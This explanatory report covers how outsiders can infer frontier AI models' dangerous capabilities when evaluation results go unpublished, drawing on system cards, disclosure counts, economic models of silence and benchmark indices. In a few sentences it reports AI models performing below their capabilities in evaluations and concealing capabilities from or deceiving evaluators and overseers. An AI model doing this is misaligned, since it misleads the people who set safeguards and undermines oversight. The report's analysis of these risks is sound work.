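# Inferring capability gains in frontier AI models when dangerous-capability evaluations are not published

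## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what do outsiders lose without its results?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual worries are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and AI systems that act outside anyone's control. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on their own models, mostly before release, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run them too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests as a key component of companies' safety policies, of their voluntary commitments to the White House, and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

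A developer normally reports the results in a system card, also called a model card, which describes the tests and safeguards for a released model. But some strong models are released without these results, and governments keep much of their own testing secret. Outsiders usually do have scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks on which developers and independent testers openly report results for many models, even if the tasks themselves are private. Most of these tasks test mathematics, coding or general science, so outsiders have to infer from the scores how well a model could help someone build weapons or break into computer systems.

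### What the tests look like

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's overview of practice among its member AI developers, lists weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and autonomous AI research as the core subjects. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive its overseers or undermine their control. These evaluations concern what a model can do rather than whether it behaves as its makers intend. As Carter Musheno notes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a model can be dangerous without misbehaving because it may do what a malicious user asks.

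The cheapest test is a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of problems with images in which the model has to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Agent tasks are longer, and the model uses tools to carry out a series of steps by itself. It might design an end-to-end plan for acquiring a pathogen, or solve a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it has to get past a practice computer's defences and find hidden information. A simulated network is a larger version of this exercise. Testers link several machines in a sealed environment and see whether the model can find weaknesses and combine them into a complete attack without human guidance.

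In expert red-teaming, specialists try to misuse the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that experts scored the help they got from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Of three chemists, two rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0, which suggests how subjective this kind of evidence can be.

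Trials with human participants come closest to measuring what people worry about. One group of novices attempts a task with the AI model, and another attempts it with only the resources they would otherwise have. The uplift is how much better the first group does. Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers do not run them for every model.

All these results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the best a model can do, using prompts, tools, computing budget and further training. They also depend on whether testers evaluated the model alone or a system, which combines the model with tools, software and a computing budget and can do more than the model alone. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

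### From a test score to a decision

Developers connect scores to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back a release. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and access limits that stop users from using an ability the model has.

OpenAI uses two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. By its definitions, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". In its *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI commits not to deploy models that pose such risks until it has built sufficient safeguards. Accordingly, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and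 in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement, and matched the safeguards to those ratings. Results can also matter well before release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that one reason for urgent work on safeguards during training was preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical cyber threshold.

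Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 shows the whole sequence for one threat. In the scenario, labelled CB-1, someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree gets significant help from the model to make and deploy a known kind of chemical or biological weapon, with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic tested the model on tasks that bear on the hard steps and set a score for each that it would consider notable: above 0.80 on two long virology tasks, and at least the expert average of 0.221 on VCT. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the long tasks and 0.58 on VCT. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments to evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, meeting all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the CB-1 threshold, and applied real-time filters, access controls, a bounty for people who report ways around the safeguards, and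 protection against theft of the model.

Anthropic had already treated earlier models the same way, so the new scores changed little. An outsider who saw only the safeguards would have learnt that it could not rule the ability out, but not that the model scored more than twice the expert average on VCT or that it mostly failed the DNA test.

A developer can skip the deeper tests if a new model's scores show that it is clearly weaker than a model the developer has already examined. The Frontier Model Forum calls this comparison a relative capability assessment. Anthropic made this comparison for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. Sonnet 5 scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation, so Anthropic placed it under the threshold for automated AI research. Outsiders who reason from benchmarks attempt much the same inference with worse data.

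### Ability, behaviour and harm

What a model can do is different from what it does for an ordinary user, and both are different from what happens in the world. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that make it up). Fable is on general release, with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters and is offered to vetted users. A request for help with a sensitive virology protocol could therefore succeed with Mythos and fail with Fable, even though the underlying ability is the same.

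Dangerous-capability evaluations try to measure that underlying ability. Anthropic therefore took several of its CB-1 scores from a "helpful-only" version with the harmlessness safeguards removed, because a refusal would otherwise look like a failure. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting only results with safeguards on makes a model look less dangerous than it may turn out to be once someone gets around them. Even with safeguards off, a test is an incomplete measure of ability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models sometimes perform below their capabilities in evaluations, and that good scores often fail to predict behaviour in real use.

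To cause harm, a person needs other resources besides a capable model. Musheno compares the harmful outcome to a gate and a person's means of reaching it to a ladder, with some rungs (money, expertise, materials, staff) already in place. AI can add rungs, for example by explaining uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply the centrifuges. The same model with the same score may therefore give almost no help to a novice who wants a nuclear weapon and a fair amount to a state programme that is short of expertise. For the same reason, a year without attacks is poor evidence that a model lacks the capability.

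### Never tested, never published, or impossible to check

Sometimes there is no result because nobody ran the test. Anthropic states that it may omit laborious work such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier. In other cases, nobody may have thought of the threat. When no test has been run, even the developer does not know the answer. The same difficulty arises with ordinary benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) could not distinguish missing ability from missing reporting, and did not treat an absent score as a sign of weakness.

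In other cases, someone runs the test but the result is not published. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists this "file-drawer" risk among the things evaluators should account for, along with tests on versions of a model other than the released one. There can be good reasons to withhold a result. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might help an attacker, and for such cases McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show the details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the card. But a company could also publish only the reassuring results. To outsiders, an unpublished result looks the same as a test that nobody ran, though people who know the result may reveal part of it by what they do next, such as delaying a release or tightening a filter.

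Developers publish some results in too little detail for anyone to check. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three system cards from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed of their time, with a 23-item checklist. At least one card gave some of the information for 16 of the items, but none gave any for the other seven. The missing items included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, and a statement of what result would have proved the card's conclusion wrong.

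Published results may also describe a different model from the one now on sale. *Silent Updates* (2026) accepts a link between the two only if the evaluation names a unique version, outsiders can still access that version, and the document gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Independent evaluators cannot easily make up for these gaps. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

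A reasonably full card lets outsiders challenge a developer's reasoning. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines and agrees with Anthropic's finding that the model falls short of CB-2, a harder threshold that concerns novel weapons. But it objects that the finding relied on a panel of perhaps fewer than ten experts, that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party check, and that the human participants in one test had, by the review's estimate, two to ten times the model's resources. Without the card, nobody could have raised the objections about the panel or the resources.

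### Level and gain

Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron 2 with only a table of benchmark scores. (Heron and its numbers are invented.) Its predecessor, Heron 1, came with a system card.

| | Heron 1 | Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General science questions | 91% | 93% |
| Coding tasks | 61% | 66% |
| General capability index | 148 | 151 |
| Virology troubleshooting (expert average: 22%) | 50% | not published |

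An outsider wants the quantity in the empty cell, and everything else in the table is only indirect evidence about it. The outsider needs to know the level, meaning how able Heron 2 is at this and whether it is past a point that calls for safeguards. They also need to know the gain, meaning how much more able it is than Heron 1.

It is sometimes possible to judge whether a model passes a threshold without knowing how much it gained. Heron 1 already scored more than twice the expert average, so Heron 2 very probably beats the experts too, whether it gained nothing or fifteen points. But if the threshold that matters is 52%, whether Heron 2 reaches it depends entirely on the gain. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point for developers, saying that a modest rise in scores may not call for deeper tests when a model is far from a threshold, but that even a small rise could be meaningful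 progress towards it when the model is close.

Gains are also easy to misjudge when the scores are public. OpenAI's card for o3 gave both o3 and the earlier o1 a score of 59% on a version of VCT where the model picks a single answer. SecureBio later tested both on the harder version, where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may be saturated, meaning that top models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. This is a conjecture, since 59% would be an odd ceiling. Changes to a test can also create apparent differences between models. When Anthropic updated its version of VCT, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order.

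The obvious way to estimate Heron 2's missing score is to predict it from the model's general ability. A general capability index summarises that ability as one number, estimated from the model's scores on many benchmarks. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Such an index is usually estimated with item response theory, a statistical method that puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)). This probability is one half when θ equals b, and it rises as θ increases relative to b. Because easy and hard tests are on the same scale, one can compare models that took different tests.

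Suppose that, across earlier models, each extra point on the index has gone with 1.5 more points on the virology test, and that Heron 1 fit this trend exactly. The predicted score for Heron 2 is then 50 + 3 × 1.5 = 54.5%, just over the 52% threshold. The difference between a model's score in one domain and the score its general capability predicts is called the residual. If the developer trained Heron 2 heavily on biology, its true score might be 62%, a residual of +7.5. If most of the effort went into coding, its score might still be 50%, a residual of −4.5, which would put it under the threshold. The benchmark table fits both cases equally well, so outsiders can't tell which is true until someone runs a virology test on Heron 2 and publishes the score.

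## Which models were released without published results, and what does the silence tell?

Like Heron 2, many models are released without published results, and the largest count of such releases covers China. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the firm found that 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result it could match to the specific model, and only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The newspaper does not explain the remaining 13.

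SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave a specific result for a named model on harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (users' tricks for getting past safeguards), toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General claims that a company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe did not count. The definition is still broad enough to include a toxicity score, which doesn't measure whether the model can help with a pathogen. At most 3.6% of releases therefore had a published dangerous-capability result, and the share is probably much lower. According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

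The count is strict in another respect. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the total consists of 741 product models and 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A developer that tests its largest model thoroughly and then releases nine smaller versions would score one in ten. Companies also name and divide their releases differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against ranking them by these percentages. The count also goes back to 2021, when hardly any developer in any country published such tests, so the pooled figure may not describe 2026 releases.

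SemiAnalysis also warned that companies may have tested privately, and there are some signs of this. DeepSeek's general documentation says the company does safety evaluations and adversarial testing. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, repeats an anonymous claim that DeepSeek runs dangerous-capability evaluations before releasing a new model but doesn't disclose them. Outsiders cannot check that claim, so it deserves little weight. Better evidence comes from CAICT, a Chinese government research institute that has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 with the help of an industry alliance. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes several of its tests of Chinese models. CAICT reports most of these tests without naming the models, so some of the 813 releases may well have results that outsiders cannot match to them.

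### American and European models

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so we cannot tell from its count how far apart the two countries are. American developers do publish more about their main models, but they have also released some with late or missing reports. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google unveiled Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, but the detailed report that Reed and colleagues later examined did not come out until 27 June. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details.

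xAI did eventually publish a card for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reuses a test from it, a set of several thousand requests that break xAI's rules, in six languages, which a second model marks as answered or refused. So a statement that some model "has no published results" needs a date. The test also shows why it matters what kind of result a developer publishes. A refusal rate would count as a disclosure under SemiAnalysis's definition, but it measures the model's behaviour and not its underlying ability.

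The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a more even comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reviewed the public documents for one flagship model from each of nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table summarizes its findings in four areas of risk.

| Flagship model | Chemical and biological | Cyber | Automated AI research | Scheming and misalignment |
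|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind), Muse Spark (Meta) | results and an assessment | results and an assessment | results and an assessment | results and an assessment |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | scores, no risk level | scores, no risk level | nothing | scores, no risk level |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | no details | one score, given as a capability | nothing | nothing |
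| DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba), Mistral Large 3 | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The gap does not follow national borders neatly. Mistral is French, and its documents contain as little as DeepSeek's. xAI is American and falls in between. Companies also don't become steadily more open. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers credited both xAI and Z.ai with sharing more about their risk assessments than before, yet six months later the institute could find no details of chemical or biological testing for Z.ai's GLM-5. Z.ai did publish a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether models can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Outsiders can still use this score, although the institute did not treat it as risk assessment because Z.ai presented it as a measure of what the model is good at.

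Even the more open developers often publish no dangerous-capability tests of the smaller, faster models they sell alongside their flagships. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that the larger Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the company's critical capability levels (Google's name for capability thresholds). Google relies on Pro's results because Flash is less capable. Those results appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, whose cyber section examines how far AI might reduce the cost of each step of a serious attack. The model card for *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* similarly refers to tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, such as GPT-5.4 Pro, raise the opposite problem, because they may be stronger than the models OpenAI tested.

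Google's reasoning is sensible as long as the smaller model is weaker at the dangerous task, not just weaker on average. A Flash model with extra training in coding could be weaker than Pro overall and still better at finding software vulnerabilities. The cards for later models do not always help a reader check this. In the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, for example, Google DeepMind writes that it has "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety", and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on known limitations. An outsider can learn from this that safeguards have changed, but not whether a test result prompted the change.

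The existence of a model card also doesn't show that a developer disclosed safety results. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* states that its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities so that users know where it is most useful. That makes it mainly a product document, so anyone counting cards as safety disclosures has to read them first.

### How complete are the results that do appear?

The most detailed comparison of chemistry and biology reporting is by Reed and colleagues, who checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 items from STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. For most tests, two analysts separately judged whether a report met each item, three people settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

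The total of 16 counts every item that at least one of the three reports at least partly covered. The reporting on any single test covered fewer. For o3, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items on an open-ended test of laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 on a set of long questions about making biological weapons. On their best-reported tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google met 5 of 19.

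Some of the omissions made it hard to tell whether a score was worrying. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, however, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Google reported confidence intervals for the virology test, which the other two companies did not. Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons without showing an example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning.

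Since Reed and colleagues picked unusually detailed reports, the average report of the time was probably worse. They have the impression that reporting has since become more detailed, and the 2026 index supports this for the leading companies. For GPT-5.5, the Future of Life Institute lists seven chemical and biological tests by OpenAI, plus outside evaluations by SecureBio and by CAISI, the US government's testing centre. One of the tests is a set of questions about protocols that experts had written down. For comparison, OpenAI reported that an expert at the 80th percentile scores 36.4% on it.

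### Reasons to publish nothing

Developers most readily justify not publishing results by saying that the model is no advance on one they have already tested. OpenAI made this argument for GPT-4.1, and Google makes it for its Flash models. If the claim is true, the silence is mildly reassuring, because the developer expects little danger from the model. But the developer makes this judgement itself, often on evidence that it does not publish.

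The more dangerous an ability is, the stronger the case for keeping details from attackers. But this justifies only limited silence. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the most sensitive parts of an example question, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in 2024. Saying whether a model needs extra safeguards hardly helps anyone build a weapon. The risk of helping attackers can therefore explain a missing protocol or test question, but it is a poor explanation for a document with no chemical or biological section at all.

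Developers may also have motives for silence that have little to do with how dangerous a model is. One is commercial secrecy. Reed and colleagues suggest it as one reason why none of the three reports fully described the elicitation, which competitors could copy. Another is avoiding contamination. If test questions become public, later models may train on them and the test loses its value.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, reports that Chinese laboratories tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that some say their shortage of computing power leaves less for testing. If so, many of the Chinese results are missing because the tests were never run. A company that treats safety as compliance will run the tests that regulators require, and Chinese regulators do not require dangerous-capability tests. According to SemiAnalysis,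 China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. A new version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, warns of models that deceive evaluators and conceal their capabilities, but it imposes no binding requirements linked to what a model can do.

### What the law makes public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct American requirement. It applies most heavily to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Future of Life Institute, these companies must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results,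 and how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 contain matching provisions.

These laws require companies to summarize the assessments that their own safety frameworks call for, but not to publish scores or run any particular test. A vague framework therefore leads to a thin report, and most frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of a company's own framework, but the same study notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a breach.

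A possible example arose in the week that California's governor signed the law, when Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that xAI had violated its own recent safety policy by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. At the time, this broke only a promise, not a law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published that December, states that it complies with the Californian law.

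SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York also permits redactions. A redaction with a stated reason is much more informative to an outsider than silence, because it confirms that a result exists and gives some idea of why the company withheld it.

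In the European Union, a regulator may see far more than the public does. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety part of the code send the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model considered as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed, even if the match is only approximate. Outsiders who find no published results for Mistral Large 3 therefore cannot tell whether a regulator has more information.

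American federal law may go further. In *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, Hashim describes the Frontier Act, a bill in Congress that would require transparency reports from all covered developers and annual independent audits of the larger ones.

### Should readers assume the worst?

A well-known argument in economics is that buyers should treat a seller's silence about quality as a bad sign. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, in which sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers if they choose. To apply the argument to AI, suppose every model has a safety score from 0 (most dangerous) to 100 (least dangerous), with scores spread evenly over the range. Each developer knows its own model's score and can publish it or keep quiet, but cannot lie.

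At first, readers assume that a silent developer has the average score, 50. Every developer above 50 then does better by publishing. Once they have all published, the silent developers' scores lie between 0 and 50, so readers lower their estimate to the new average, 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then publish too. The estimate falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI models, readers could treat every missing system card as a sign of a poor score.

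This reasoning breaks down once some developers have no result to publish. Ronald Dye worked out the consequences in 1985. Suppose half of the developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. Their models average 50, and they stay silent whatever happens, so a developer with a bad result can hide among them. In the example, developers who know that their score is below about 41 stay silent, those above it publish, and readers who reason correctly estimate a silent model's score at about 41, only nine points below the average. In general, if a fraction q of developers have no result, the threshold is 100 × √q / (1 + √q), which is 24 when q is one tenth. Readers can infer less from silence when more developers skip testing, and the Asia Society's account suggests that this is fairly common in China.

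The drawbacks of publishing, such as staff time, lost secrets or bad press, have a similar effect. Suppose they are as bad for a developer as losing 10 points in readers' eyes. The developer will then publish only if its score minus 10 is higher than the score readers assume for silent developers. This time the process stops at 20. The silent developers' scores range from 0 to 20, readers correctly assume 10, and a developer with a score of exactly 20 gains nothing by publishing, since 20 − 10 = 10.

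Both calculations assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people who received no number guessed too favourably about the number the other player was hiding, and that players withheld more than the theory predicts. Some readers of AI safety documents judge silence more harshly. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment, though the institute concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. But an F from a nonprofit does a company little harm if its customers don't care.

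A more basic problem is that the argument works only if everyone agrees on which results are bad, and for AI models they don't. A high score for finding software vulnerabilities worries regulators but attracts security companies, and that appeal is presumably why Z.ai published its CyberGym result. A developer might also withhold a low score because it would show that its model is behind its competitors.

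Developers do sometimes publish bad news. In the 2026 index, three of the four companies that reported fully on chemical and biological risk published a worrying conclusion. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High capability, Anthropic could not be confident that Claude Opus 4.7 fell short of its threshold for known weapons, and Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" before safeguards. Only Google reported a model below its threshold. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, but there is a plausible reason why some developers would publish such results. A company that runs its model on its own servers can report a worrying result, describe the filters it has put in place, and still release the model. A company can't offer that reassurance if anyone can download its model, because users can remove the safeguards. It therefore has more reason to withhold a worrying result, or not to look for one.

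### How far silence should move an estimate

Even when silence is not an admission, it can be some evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Take 100 models, with invented numbers throughout. Suppose that 20 of them would give a worrying result in a proper test, whether or not anyone has run it. Suppose also that developers stay silent about 90% of the worrying models and 60% of the others. That makes 18 silent models that are worrying and 48 that are not. Of the 66 silent models, 18 are worrying, which is about 27%. As a formula:

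P(worrying | silent) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

Silence therefore raises the probability from 20% to 27%, which is useful to know but does not justify treating the model as if it had failed a test. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two rates of silence, here 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, not on how often the developer is silent overall. The next table keeps the starting probability at 20% and varies the two rates.

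| The developer | Silent if worrying | Silent if not | Probability of a worrying result, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| hardly ever publishes | 98% | 96% | 20% |
| publishes for some models, and less often when the news is bad | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| nearly always publishes, except when the news is bad | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| publishes mainly when a model needs safeguards | 30% | 60% | 11% |

The first row resembles the Chinese developers in SemiAnalysis's count. When 96% of releases come without a result, one more is uninformative, and the estimate has to rest on other evidence about the model. The third row describes a developer that breaks its habit of publishing, which is alarming. A legal duty to publish moves developers towards that row because it makes silence for harmless reasons rarer. The last row fits a company that tests its flagships and relies on those results for its smaller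 models. Its silence is reassuring if it has correctly judged which models are weaker.

Before putting a release in the third row, an outsider should rule out more ordinary explanations. The report may be late, as it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The developer may consider the model a version of one it has already covered. It may also have changed its policy for all its models, in which case its past practice is no longer a guide.

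The starting probability usually matters more than any of this. With the original rates of silence, 90% and 60%, a starting probability of 5% rises to about 7%, and one of 50% rises to 60%. Heron 2's starting probability should be high, because its predecessor came close to the 52% threshold and its benchmark scores predict that it will pass. How high depends on how well public benchmarks predict dangerous capabilities.

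## How well do public benchmarks predict dangerous capabilities?

Heron 2's coding score can help an outsider guess its virology score only if earlier models that were better at coding also tended to be better at virology. The usual check is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on the two tests. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

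Epoch AI calculated the correlation between models' scores on every pair of 17 public benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. (Its write-up also gives the number of benchmarks as 15.) The median was 0.79 for two tests in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for tests from different categories. The small gap is encouraging, because if mathematics results predict coding results nearly as well as they predict other mathematics results, they may also be somewhat informative about virology. But Epoch sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so these figures don't show how well any benchmark predicts biology or cybersecurity capabilities.

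They are also probably too high for most of the comparisons that outsiders care about. Epoch points out that a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common, and that models released years apart will rank alike on almost any test. One of its benchmarks, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, includes scores for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and it is obvious without a benchmark that the later model is better at virology.

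An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Take nine models from three generations, ranked from 1 (weakest) to 9 (strongest).

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in coding | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Rank in virology | 3, 2, 1 | 6, 5, 4 | 9, 8, 7 |

Within each generation, the virology ranking is the reverse of the coding ranking, so the correlation is −1. Over all nine models, the squared differences between each model's two ranks add up to 24. The rank correlation for n models is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 144/720 = 0.8. That is higher than Epoch's median, even though using coding scores to pick the more dangerous of two models from the same year would give the wrong answer every time.

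Real models surely differ less sharply from the overall trend than those in this example, but it shows that a correlation of 0.73 across several years can coexist with a much weaker one among models released in the same few months. An outsider who wants to compare a new model with its rivals, or with a predecessor from the previous spring, needs to know the correlation within that short period.

### From many scores to one number

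Because benchmark scores agree so much, Epoch summarises them in its general capability index, the ECI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index currently draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects a model's index to its score on any one of them:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the item response formula given earlier for a single question, with three changes. It uses the model's ECI (C) as its ability and the benchmark's difficulty (D) in place of the question's, and it adds a slope (a) that determines how quickly the predicted score changes as C moves away from D.

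For a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, the formula gives these scores:

| Model's index (C) | 140 | 150 | 155 | 165 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 27% | 50% | 62% | 82% | 88% |

A model that goes from 150 to 155 on the index gains 12 percentage points, while one that goes from 165 to 170 gains only 6. Epoch AI has measured the best models improving by 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that pace, five points is about four months of progress.

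The slope matters as much as the difficulty. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model improves from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. So an outsider who knows that a model gained ten index points can't tell how much its virology score changed without also knowing the virology test's slope and difficulty. They can estimate those only if results from enough other models have been published.

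Epoch estimates C, D and a from overlaps, where the same model has taken several tests or several models have taken the same test. Suppose, for example, that every test has a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 50% on test A and 73% on test B, so B is ten points easier than A. Model Y has taken only test B and scores 50% on it, so Y is ten points below X. The formula then predicts that Y would score 27% on test A.

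Real scores are noisy and never fit together this neatly, so Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best fit the whole table. It reports a range of plausible values for each model, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The table has many gaps. One version described by Epoch AI held 1,123 results for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

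Heron 2's score is also missing. The formula gives an estimate of 54.5% for a virology test with a difficulty of 148 and a slope of 0.06, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.06 × 3)) = 0.545.

We can test such estimates by comparing the scores of models with nearly the same index. In Epoch's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 nano, each at a particular reasoning setting, both had an index of 139.2, but Claude scored 58% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5 nano scored 74%. Sometimes the model with the higher index scores lower. A June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had an index of 146.2 and GPT-5 mini had 144.1, but on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, Gemini scored 10% and GPT-5 mini scored 20%.

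Most predictions are closer than these. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the individual benchmarks, with the lowest at 0.46. But each of those benchmarks helped determine the index, which inflates the correlations. Dangerous-capability evaluations are usually not part of the index, so we should expect larger errors when predicting their results.

The index will be misleading for some models in predictable ways. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about misuse, because a small model built only for hacking could score poorly on general benchmarks. The index can also be too high, because developers can train for the benchmarks themselves. Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models (which anyone can download) do this more aggressively.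 Any estimate of dangerous ability based on an inflated index would also be too high.

### One ability, or many trained at once?

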